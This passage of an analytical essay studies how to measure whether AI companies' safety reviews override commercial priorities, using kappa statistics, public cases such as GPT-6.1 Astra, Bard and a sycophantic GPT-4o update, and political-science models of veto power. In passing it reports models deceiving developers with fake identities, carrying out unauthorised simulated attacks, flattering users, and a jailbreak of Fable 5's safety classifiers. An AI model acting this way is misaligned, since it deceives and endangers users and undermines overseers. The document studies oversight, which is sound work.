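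Coders should judge what reviewers asked for, whether or not they got it. Otherwise they might use one standard for overrides and another for overruled objections. If a coder removes three of the seven overruled objections as trivial, the contested success rate rises from 65% to 76%. Removing three of the overrides for the same reason would lower it to 59%.

The federal agencies that OIRA reviewed also disagreed about this. Some recorded every edit, while others thought that only changes to the text of the regulation were substantive. GAO sorted changes into three levels. "Significant" changes affected a rule's scope, impact, or estimated costs and benefits, as when the Environmental Protection Agency removed manganese from a list of hazardous substances at OIRA's suggestion. "Other material changes" affected the explanation published with the rule. The third level covered minor edits and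 changes that OIRA had not suggested. GAO's middle level is closer to a minor alteration than to a material change as defined here, so comparing figures requires checking the definitions as well as the labels.

Neither the reviewers nor the product team should do the coding, since both have an interest in how the result looks. At GAO, several staff members coded each rule independently, met to agree on a classification and then checked the results with OIRA and the agencies. An AI company could use its internal auditors in the same way. They would need training, because some judgements are much harder to make consistently than others. McHugh, writing about medical research, contrasts recording whether a patient survived with recording how red the skin around a wound is. Similarly, auditors would find it easier to agree on whether a product shipped than on whether a change to it was material.

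The company should test how often the coders agree before they discuss the cases, since coders who meet to reach consensus will usually reach it. Suppose two coders separately examine the 60 alterations. Each marks 12 as material, but only eight of these are the same. Both mark 44 as minor, so they agree on 52 of the 60, or 87%.

This sounds better than it is, because two people who mostly answer "minor" will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

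kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If each coder marked 20% of cases as material at random, they would agree 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.867 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify shoulder injuries, uses a common scale on which 0.58 counts as "moderate" and anything above 0.80 as "almost perfect". The study calls these categories arbitrary, so the company shouldn't treat a particular score as a pass.

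Kappa also depends on which cases the coders examine. A test of all 200 reviews would include many that leave little room for disagreement, such as the 120 with no request and the three blocks. If the coders agreed on all the added cases, the same eight disagreements would give a kappa of about 0.82, and the company could describe its coding as almost perfect. The company should test the coders only on cases that require judgement.

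Rare findings cause a different problem because kappa varies with how common a finding is (*Understanding interobserver agreement*, 2005). If each coder had marked only five of the 60 alterations as material, and only one had been marked by both, they would still have agreed on 52 cases, but kappa would have fallen to about 0.13. Since material changes are likely to be uncommon, the company should publish the raw table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa.

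It should also show how the disagreements affect the results. Counting only the eight alterations that both coders thought material would make the share materially changed 10.5%, and counting all 16 that at least one coder thought material would make it 14.5%. Readers can judge the effect on the final figure better from this range than from a kappa of 0.58.

### Changes forced from outside

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's foreign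 employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) called the order the government's biggest step yet to restrict access to the most advanced AI models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic thought the export controls were out of proportion, because its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. A senior official instead blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The government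 lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

The withdrawal belongs on the separate list of changes with an outside cause, because Anthropic was acting on a government order that it publicly disagreed with. The withdrawal also came after release, so it wasn't the result of a safety review in the sense used here. A careless coder could still classify it as an override, since Anthropic took a valuable product off the market over a safety concern and against its own commercial interest.

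The changes to Fable 5's safeguards are less straightforward. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Before launch, Anthropic set these to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier release and expected this to frustrate users. During the suspension, it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding work.

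Both changes made the product less useful to some customers, so both were probably material. The first was Anthropic's own choice and would count as an override if a product team had opposed it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether one did. The second had an outside cause, even if the company's safety staff welcomed the new classifier.

Misclassifying one such case can greatly change a company's figures. Suppose the imaginary company withdrew a product worth $500 million on government orders and counted this as an override. Its contested success rate would rise only from 65% to 67%, but its revenue-weighted rate would rise from 10% to 60%.

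Outside pressure can be less explicit than an order. Reviewers may ask for stricter safeguards because they expect a regulator to require them or because a large customer has complained. Excluding all these cases would leave too few to count, and responding to such pressure early is part of a reviewer's job. A narrower rule would exclude a case only if an outside body had already required the change when the company made its decision.

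The dates in the log matter most when reviewers ask for a change, the company refuses, and a government later imposes it. The refusal should still be counted as an overruled objection, and the forced change should go on the separate list. Otherwise the count would omit a dispute that the reviewers lost.

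## What do the known cases show?

Outsiders can't see companies' decision logs, so they can count only the cases that happen to become public. Six such cases, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, include no clear example of a safety review overriding commercial priorities. In two, the company chose the more cautious course, but no report identifies a product team that opposed it. In two others, the company went ahead with the product despite reviewers' doubts.

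| Case | Who raised concerns | What happened | Commercial cost of caution | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, September 2026 | Researchers testing the model | OpenAI cancelled the launch and released a successor in November | Some weeks without a new flagship | Unclear, because no opposition is known |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, April 2026 | Not disclosed | Only selected organisations got access | Sales to the general public | Unclear, because no opposition is known |
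| GPT-4o update, OpenAI, April 2025 | Expert testers | OpenAI shipped the update and withdrew it days later | Holding back an update that users liked | Probably an overruled objection |
| GPT-4 test in India, Microsoft, 2022 | Nobody beforehand | Microsoft ran the test before the safety board had reviewed it | A later start to testing | Unclear, because the review was bypassed |
| Bard, Google, March 2023 | Two reviewers | Google launched the chatbot as an experiment | Falling further behind ChatGPT | Overruled objection, though Google disputes the account |
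| Adult content in ChatGPT, OpenAI, 2025–26 | Outside advisers and at least one executive | OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it | Unknown | Unclear, because the reasons were mixed |

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a block or a delay?

OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the Wall Street Journal article that broke the story on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with a task.

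GPT-6 Astra set a low safety standard in some respects. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives the example of the model creating fake identities to deceive software developers. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI gave up an upgrade, not its whole flagship business.

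The decision still came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. Its annual developer conference began the next day, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes it less likely that OpenAI cancelled the launch as a publicity stunt. But OpenAI did release two cheaper models from the GPT-6.1 generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as part of the company's effort to offer near-flagship performance for less money.

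In early news reports, Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

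OpenAI never shipped GPT-6.1 Astra, so on a strict reading it blocked that version. But GPT-6.2 Astra is probably a repaired version of the same product, and if so, "delayed" is the better description. Jackson reports that OpenAI intended to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model while working on the failings that had stopped the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the public document on the new model's safety, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company was still examining at least one kind of dishonesty. Customers who expected an upgrade in October got one 17 to 47 days late, depending on which day OpenAI had planned to release it.

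Whether a case is labeled a block or a delay matters mainly if cases are weighted by money. If a block counts as the loss of a full year's sales, a delay of 17 to 47 days would count as only 5% to 13% of that, assuming steady sales and no lasting damage from the wait.

Nothing published since September shows that anyone opposed the decision. OpenAI had planned to launch within days or weeks, but product teams set launch dates before they have all the test results, so the plan doesn't show that anyone objected. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which a company would say whether the decision was unanimous or bitterly disputed.

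### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not offer it to the public. Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and then to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic expanded the programme, called Project Glasswing, to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

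This looks like a large sacrifice. Anthropic had a model that was ahead of its competitors' and chose not to sell it to most customers. It also promised the participants up to $100 million in free use. The public got a model of the same class about nine weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, an observer would have recorded a block in April and might have changed it to a delay in June.

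Anthropic recovered some of the cost by charging participants once they had used up their credits. It charged $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the price Rojas gives for GPT-6.2 Astra. Given that price, the model was probably expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve it to millions of people anyway.

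Giving the strongest tools to a few big companies first can also help sales, because it is a good way to meet large customers. OpenAI later took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, giving only a handful of partners its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Anthropic's stated reason may still be true, but its commercial staff had less reason to object than the size of the forgone market suggests.

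Anthropic has not said which of its reviewers, if any, asked for the restriction. It stated in the model's system card that the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written safety rules, did not require the restriction. Anthropic deserves credit for going beyond its rules, but because it did, we can't use them to infer who proposed the restriction or who had to be persuaded. The restriction could have been an override, an agreed material change, or the chief executive's own idea.

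### The GPT-4o update that users liked

The clearest evidence of reviewers being overruled comes from OpenAI itself. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in a 2 May post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

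According to the post, OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, partly by rewarding it for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good. So did an A/B test, which compares how a small group of users responds to the new version with how others respond to the old one. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

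OpenAI employs expert testers to talk to each new model before launch and judge whether it behaves sensibly. Some of them, however, felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the good results. The company considered holding the update back because of their impressions, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. In the post, OpenAI called this "the wrong call".

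In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that users given the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, which makes the commercial incentive clearer. They also reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had noticed its tendency to flatter and discussed the problem internally before the launch. If that is right, the testers' worry was more specific than OpenAI implied in its post.

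This case should count as an overruled objection. Strictly, an objection requires a request for a material change, and OpenAI's post describes only a feeling that something was wrong, so a strict coder could file the case under "no change requested". But OpenAI's leaders understood the testers' comments as a possible reason to withhold the update, weighed them against the usage figures, and went with the figures. A log limited to formal requests would miss most objections of this kind, because testers with a hunch and no data are unlikely to demand a block.

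Keeping the old version for a few more weeks would probably have cost OpenAI little, because the update was an improvement to GPT-4o, which it was already selling, and not a new source of income. OpenAI still gave good engagement figures more weight than the experts' views. Reviewers can therefore be overruled even when less than hundreds of millions of dollars is at stake.

OpenAI responded by changing its rules. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. Seventeen months later, it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had become more deceptive. The new rule may explain the different outcome. It may also have helped that the researchers in 2026 had test scores as evidence, whereas the testers of GPT-4o had only their judgement.

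### A test that skipped the safety board

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to check new models for serious risks before either company released them. That year, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in June 2024 that some employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. By his account, the board found out only after reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

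Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, telling Roose that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company corrected itself, saying that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later. This correction is the strongest evidence in the case, since Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him and Microsoft had nothing to gain by confirming his account.

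OpenAI's own directors apparently did not know either. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, they learned that Microsoft had skipped the review only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry: it wanted to challenge Google in search. It launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023, a few months after the test. But nobody has shown that it deliberately avoided the board. The staff who ran the test may have thought that a small experiment didn't count as a release, or may not have known that the rule applied to them.

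The case fits neither of the two main categories. The reviewers had no chance to object before the test began, so it isn't an overruled objection. If the company recorded only the later approval, a coder would see a review in which nobody asked for a change and classify it as routine. The skipped review would then be included in the total used to calculate the override rate. The log needs a separate count of launches and tests that went ahead before their review was finished, with dates showing the order of events.

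### The risk assessment for Bard

Google was under heavy commercial pressure. ChatGPT had become very popular after its release in November 2022, and Google's executives worried that it would threaten the company's search business. Google presented its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for it included a factual mistake, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

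Earlier that month, two members of Google's Responsible Innovation team had submitted a risk assessment recommending that the company block the launch. Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported this in the New York Times in April 2023, citing two people who knew about the process. The reviewers thought Bard was not ready because, despite its safeguards, it could make false and dangerous statements. According to these sources, the team's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks.

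Gennai disagreed with this description. She told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the assessment and added more risks for the company to consider. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. Gennai said further training, safeguards and warnings to users had made Bard safer.

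In both versions, reviewers recommended against a launch, their director removed the recommendation, and Google launched the product. The versions differ on whether the reviewers had any right to make a recommendation and whether the edited document was more accurate. Those questions matter for judging Gennai's conduct, but they have little effect on the classification. The reviewers wanted the launch blocked and it went ahead, so this is an overruled objection even if their director had good reasons.

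Google's reply supports one argument for a different result. If the debates persuaded the company to limit the launch, with a waiting list and labels calling Bard an experiment, the reviewers partly succeeded. But they had reportedly asked Google not to launch Bard at all.

The person who overruled the reviewers ran the safety team, not the product. This makes the case more worrying for anyone counting overrides, because the dispute ended before it reached the people deciding on the launch. Executives who read only the final assessment would have seen a list of risks without a recommendation to stop. A decision log based on that document would show no objection, and Google could truthfully report that product managers had never overruled the safety team's advice. To prevent this, a company would have to save the reviewers' original assessments before any manager on the safety or product side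 could edit them.

### Adult content in ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, which he presented as a way to "treat adult users like adults". In December, OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 so that it could improve its system for estimating users' ages. In early March 2026 it postponed the feature again, this time saying that other work mattered more to more of its users. Late that month, it shelved the plan indefinitely.

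OpenAI's council of outside advisers on user wellbeing had unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January, the Wall Street Journal reported. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to access the feature. The second fear had some basis, because the age system had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, according to the newspaper.

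The Journal also reported that a vice-president in charge of product policy had spoken against the feature before OpenAI dismissed her in January. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

At the end of January, this looked like an overruled objection, because OpenAI had heard its advisers and was still preparing to launch. By the end of March, the advisers had what they wanted. A log should count only the final result, which would make this case an override.

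But the advisers may not have been the reason. OpenAI was moving staff and computing power from consumer experiments to coding tools and business customers. It was also facing lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for deaths and mental health crises, which made a sexual chatbot a much greater legal risk. The Financial Times reported that some investors also had doubts, and that OpenAI wanted to study the long-term effects of such conversations before deciding. If a company drops a feature to pursue something more profitable, that isn't a case of safety review overriding commercial priorities.

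The delays also had different causes. The December postponement was mostly about safety, since OpenAI wanted better age checks and apparently nobody opposed it. The company said the March delay was about priorities. A single log entry would have to combine both delays with the January objections and the final decision to shelve the feature, so the result would depend on which reason the coder thought was most important. OpenAI's internal records might settle this, but the case is unclear from outside.

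It is also hard to say how much money, if any, OpenAI lost by being cautious here. Adult content might have attracted subscribers, and competitors already offered it. But it might equally have driven away schools and employers, whose business OpenAI wanted more. If executives had concluded by March that the feature would lose money overall, then by that point there were both safety and commercial reasons not to release it.

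### Why these cases don't give a rate

A generous reader could count GPT-6.1 Astra, Mythos Preview and adult content as wins for reviewers and the other three cases as losses, for a success rate of 50%. A strict reader would count only the two cases in which reviewers probably objected and lost, for a rate of 0%. Neither figure is useful, partly because the classifications are uncertain but mostly because wins and losses become public in different ways.

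Companies tend to announce their own restraint. OpenAI told the news site Axios first when it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model. Such news can help a company's reputation with regulators and customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public while they argued over whether to slow down. The benefit isn't guaranteed, given the nervous investors Jackson mentions, but a company can at least choose when to announce a delay and how to word it.

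Defeats usually become public because someone other than the company reveals them. Employees or former employees told reporters about Bard and the test in India. Lawsuits can also reveal internal disputes by bringing out documents and staff testimony that the company would never have published. In one lawsuit, the family of a teenager who died by suicide accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing for the original GPT-4o into a week. But most disputes have neither an injured person willing to sue nor an employee willing to take the risk of leaking.

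The effect on the numbers can be enormous. Suppose a share *a* of all overrides becomes public, and a share *b* of all overruled objections. The true ratio of wins to losses is then:

true wins ÷ true losses = (known wins ÷ known losses) × (b ÷ a)

With three known wins and three known losses, the true ratio of wins to losses is *b* divided by *a*. If losses are ten times as likely as wins to come out, reviewers win ten disputes for every one they lose, or 91%. Their success rate is only 9% if wins are ten times as likely to be announced as losses are to leak. Nobody outside these companies knows *a* or *b*, and they surely differ from one company to the next. A company whose staff are afraid to talk to journalists will have a low *b*, which will make its record look better.

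Outsiders are also more likely to learn that a company ignored a safety warning if the product later fails. OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-4o because users were sharing examples of absurd flattery within days of the launch. If the testers' hunch had been wrong, or the damage had appeared more slowly, the company would have had no reason to say publicly that it had ignored them. By contrast, when a safety override stops a dangerous product early, no accident follows, and outsiders don't notice that the product is missing unless the company had already announced it.

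Cases in which safety lost can also take longer to become public than cases in which it won. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on the day it became news, but the public didn't hear about the test in India for about a year and a half. Both cases in which the company chose caution date from 2026, and all three in which it didn't are from 2025 or earlier. AI companies may have become more careful, since their models have also become much more dangerous. But the same pattern would appear if the companies had not changed and the cases in which safety lost in 2026 hadn't leaked yet.

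OpenAI's post shows that a large developer has put good usage figures ahead of its expert testers' judgment, and Microsoft's correction shows that a model reached users before the safety board had reviewed it. The known cases can't show whether such decisions are typical, because there are only six in about four years, nearly all about famous products, while Microsoft alone carries out thousands of reviews a year. Most disputes between reviewers and product teams probably concern filters, customer contracts or launch dates that journalists never hear about.

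## Why can a low override rate mean either a strong or a weak safety team?

With a complete decision log, outsiders would no longer have to rely on leaks and company announcements, but they still couldn't tell how much influence the safety reviewers have. Influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the reviewers, and a company can log only what happened. Two companies could each accurately report an override rate of 1%, even though one shipped one dangerous product and the other shipped 90.

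### Influence as a difference

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They would all do so, but he would have no power over them, because they were going to keep to the right anyway. A police officer who makes drivers turn when they would have gone straight on does have power. Dahl expressed the idea as a subtraction:

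M = p₁ − p₂

Here M is one person's power over another's action. The probability of the action is p₁ if the first person tries to bring it about and p₂ if they do nothing. Dahl's example was a student with a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatened to fail him and the chance rose to 99%, M would be 0.98.

Suppose a company drops 95% of the voice-cloning products its teams propose, but would have dropped 90% without safety reviewers because its lawyers dislike such products. The reviewers' influence is 0.05. The same company drops 40% of proposed companion chatbots and would have dropped 5% without reviewers, so their influence there is 0.35. The reviewers have seven times as much influence on chatbots, even though the company drops chatbots less than half as often. The log would include the 95% and the 40%, but not the 90% or the 5%.

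OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the company would have cancelled the model for commercial reasons anyway, p₂ was already close to 1 and the reviewers had little influence on the result, however forcefully they argued.

Dahl's measure can even be negative, as in his example of a son who responds to his father's every request to mow the lawn by going swimming. Safety reviewers would have negative influence if engineers took bigger risks because they trusted the reviewers to catch their mistakes, though the reviewers might still win many disputes.

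Dahl knew that researchers could rarely collect the data his definition requires, but he argued that a clear definition at least helps them see what is wrong with the measures they use instead. Compared with his definition, the override rate has two main faults. It misses the changes product teams make to their plans before review, and it counts only disagreements that reach a formal decision, which aren't typical of the rest.

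### What product teams drop before review

If reviewers blocked a feature last year because it read users' private messages, a sensible product manager won't propose a similar one this year. The company logs no override, even though the reviewers' earlier decision prevented a second dangerous product.

Carl Friedrich, another political scientist, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. He gave the example of Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once. Crowe's count understated the public's influence, because officials discussed almost every day how the public and Parliament would react to their plans, and they avoided the ones they might have had to reverse.

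Political scientists have worked out the logic in detail for the US president's veto. In the simplest model described in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), Congress knows exactly which bills the president would sign and passes the one it likes best among them. The president never vetoes anything, but the possibility of a veto still changes which laws Congress passes.

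The model also fits a safety team with the power to stop a launch. Suppose a company has a security tool that helps both defenders and attackers. The product team wants to give it to 10 million users. The reviewers would prefer 4 million, and if they use their veto, nobody gets it. They judge any proposal by its distance from 4 million, so they'll accept up to 8 million, which is as far from 4 million as zero is. The product team knows this and proposes 8 million. The reviewers approve it and the log shows no dispute, even though the threat of their veto has kept the tool from 2 million people.

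Now suppose the reviewers would prefer 6 million but would accept up to 12 million. The product team therefore proposes the full 10 million and gets it. The log again contains no dispute, but this time the veto changed nothing. Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the extent of a president's veto power from how often the president uses it.

When a product team anticipates reviewers' objections, this only partly protects the public. In the first version, the product team offers the least that the reviewers will accept, so the reviewers consider the result no better than blocking the tool. Reviewers who can only advise have even less effect, because the product team needs to worry about their objections only if the chief executive is likely to side with them.

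Congress has to guess what the president will sign, and it sometimes guesses wrong. Cameron explains in *The Presidential Veto* that vetoes require both a policy disagreement and some uncertainty. If the same is true at AI companies, a strict safety team with clear rules should block fewer products than an equally strict but unpredictable one. Blocks should also be more common when a company starts building something new, because product teams haven't yet learned what the safety team will approve.

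Cameron's figures also suggest that the number of vetoes is a poor measure of a president's power. Presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but up to 20% of very important ones when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. Since 1950, they have averaged about 3.5 vetoes per two-year Congress when one party controlled both and more than 12 when it didn't, excluding the most trivial kinds of veto. Their constitutional power to veto didn't change, so the number of vetoes must have depended heavily on how much the two sides disagreed.

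Gerald Ford used the veto unusually often because he faced large opposition majorities in Congress and had few other ways to influence legislation. A safety team that blocks many products may be in a similar position. If nobody listens to its reviewers during the design stage, they can only object at the end.

Presidents can also get concessions by threatening a veto. According to *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, vetoes have fallen sharply over about three decades, while presidents have continued to threaten them routinely. Cameron reports that Congress often compromises after a threat. A safety reviewer can apply similar pressure by telling a product manager during planning that a feature will never pass review.

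However, safety reviewers don't deserve credit for every idea that a team drops. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describe an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but if he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have halted for an unarmed sentry too, so the gun gave the sentry no power over him. Similarly, a product team may drop a dangerous idea because its own members think it is wrong. The public benefits just as much, but not because of the reviewers, and the benefit may disappear if the company hires less scrupulous people.

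Bachrach and Baratz also mention people who give way because they misread what someone else wants. Product teams that overestimate how strict their reviewers are could drop harmless, useful ideas. The log would omit this drawback of safety review along with the benefits.

Anticipation is hard to measure directly. Cameron could not compare presidents with and without the veto, because every president has had it. AI companies vary in how much power they give reviewers, but they also differ in their products, staff and finances. One large company could make a cleaner comparison by introducing a stricter review in some product groups a year before others and checking whether those groups' proposals changed. It would have to limit the experiment to low-risk products, where anticipation matters least.

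### Which disagreements become formal disputes

Reviewers and product teams settle many of their disagreements without asking anyone to decide. The ones they can't settle are unusual, much as lawsuits that go to trial are unusual. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that trials are not a random sample of legal disputes, because trials are expensive and two sides who expect the same result have good reason to settle. In their model, a case goes to trial only if the two sides disagree enough about the plaintiff's chances:

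plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ damages at stake

Both sides estimate the probability that the plaintiff will win. Suppose reviewers think they have a 60% chance of persuading the chief executive to delay a launch, while the product manager puts their chance at 30%. If a formal dispute would take time and goodwill from the two sides worth 20% of what is at stake, they'll have one, because their estimates differ by 30 percentage points, which is more than 20. But if the product plainly breaks company policy, both sides may put the reviewers' chance near 95%. The product manager will then agree to wait, and the company will log an agreed change.

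Close cases are the most likely to produce a large enough gap between the two sides' estimates. Klerman and Lee illustrate this in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) with two sides who disagree slightly about the facts, by one standard deviation (a measure of how large their errors usually are). If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal borderline, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees a 16% chance that the plaintiff will win. If the plaintiff instead thinks the case is two standard deviations on the losing side, those estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%. The same disagreement about the facts produces a gap of 34 percentage points in the first case and about 2 in the second.

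Priest and Klein concluded from this that if both sides predict very accurately and have equal amounts at stake, plaintiffs should win about half of all trials, whether the law is generous to them or harsh. Under the same conditions, reviewers at an AI company would win about half their disputes whether the chief executive was cautious or reckless. The disputes under a cautious chief executive would concern minor risks, while those under a reckless one would concern serious dangers that reviewers had a slight hope of stopping.

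The evidence for the 50% figure is weak. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies of trial results find a different rate, though many couldn't test the theory properly. The evidence that trials are unrepresentative is much better. In one study Klerman and Lee describe, Studdert and Mello had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled. Claims in which the experts found a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims in which they found none. Anyone who looked only at trials would have underestimated how often doctors were at fault.

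The same distortion could affect a safety team's record. If product teams fix the clearest dangers without a dispute, only the doubtful cases are left to contest, and the reviewers may lose most of them. An effective team could therefore have a low contested success rate. But Klerman and Lee also describe a study of New York injury lawyers' cases in which settlements and expected trial awards were almost identical, which suggests little or no selection in those disputes.

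A company could use Studdert and Mello's method to find out how its disputed reviews differ from the rest. It would give outside experts a random sample of undisputed reviews and ask which products they would have stopped. If they would have stopped many, the company would know that its disputed reviews were a poor guide to the others.

### Two firms with the same override rate

Suppose two firms each have 1,000 product ideas in a year, of which 100 are dangerous. Harmless ideas pass review without objections, and product teams oppose every attempt to stop a dangerous one.

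At the strong firm, product teams know that reviewers usually win, so they drop 90 of their 100 dangerous ideas before review. They submit the other ten anyway, and reviewers stop nine. At the weak firm, product teams don't expect reviewers to stop them, so they submit all 100 dangerous ideas, and reviewers stop ten.

| | Strong firm | Weak firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ideas | 100 | 100 |
| Dropped before review | 90 | 0 |
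| All decisions reviewed | 910 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by reviewers | 9 | 10 |
| Override rate | 9 ÷ 910 = 0.99% | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |
| Dangerous products shipped | 1 | 90 |

The two override rates are practically the same, and the firm that shipped 90 dangerous products has the slightly higher one. The difference in the number of reviews doesn't help an outsider tell the firms apart, because the outsider doesn't know how many ideas either firm started with. The firms may not know either, because many ideas are dropped in conversation.

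If every dangerous idea would have shipped without reviewers, the reviewers' influence by Dahl's measure is 0.99 at the strong firm and 0.10 at the weak one. If the strong firm's product teams would have dropped 60 of the 90 ideas anyway, for legal or moral reasons, its reviewers' influence falls to 0.39. In both cases, the strong firm ships one dangerous product and has the same log.

The contested success rate seems to distinguish the strong firm from the weak one. If reviewers object to every dangerous idea they see, they win nine of ten disputes (90%) at the strong firm and ten of 100 (10%) at the weak firm.

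But this works only if reviewers at the weak firm keep objecting after losing 90% of the time. Suppose they learn which ten objections will succeed and raise only those. Their success rate rises to 100%, and the weak firm appears to have the better safety record even though it still ships 90 dangerous products. If they raised 11 objections and won ten, their success rate would be 91%, still higher than the strong firm's.

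A larger sample wouldn't correct the ranking. If both firms were ten times the size, the statistical uncertainty around their override rates would shrink, and readers would become more confident in the wrong ranking, even if nobody had manipulated the figures.

### Objections that reviewers keep to themselves

Safety staff have good reasons to choose their objections carefully. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on responsible AI (RAI) work, cites several studies in which people who argued for more responsible technology often met resistance from company leaders. Some former OpenAI safety researchers have said that colleagues there were afraid to speak. Even reviewers who aren't afraid may stop getting invited to meetings if they lose every week, so it can be sensible to save their credibility for the worst cases.

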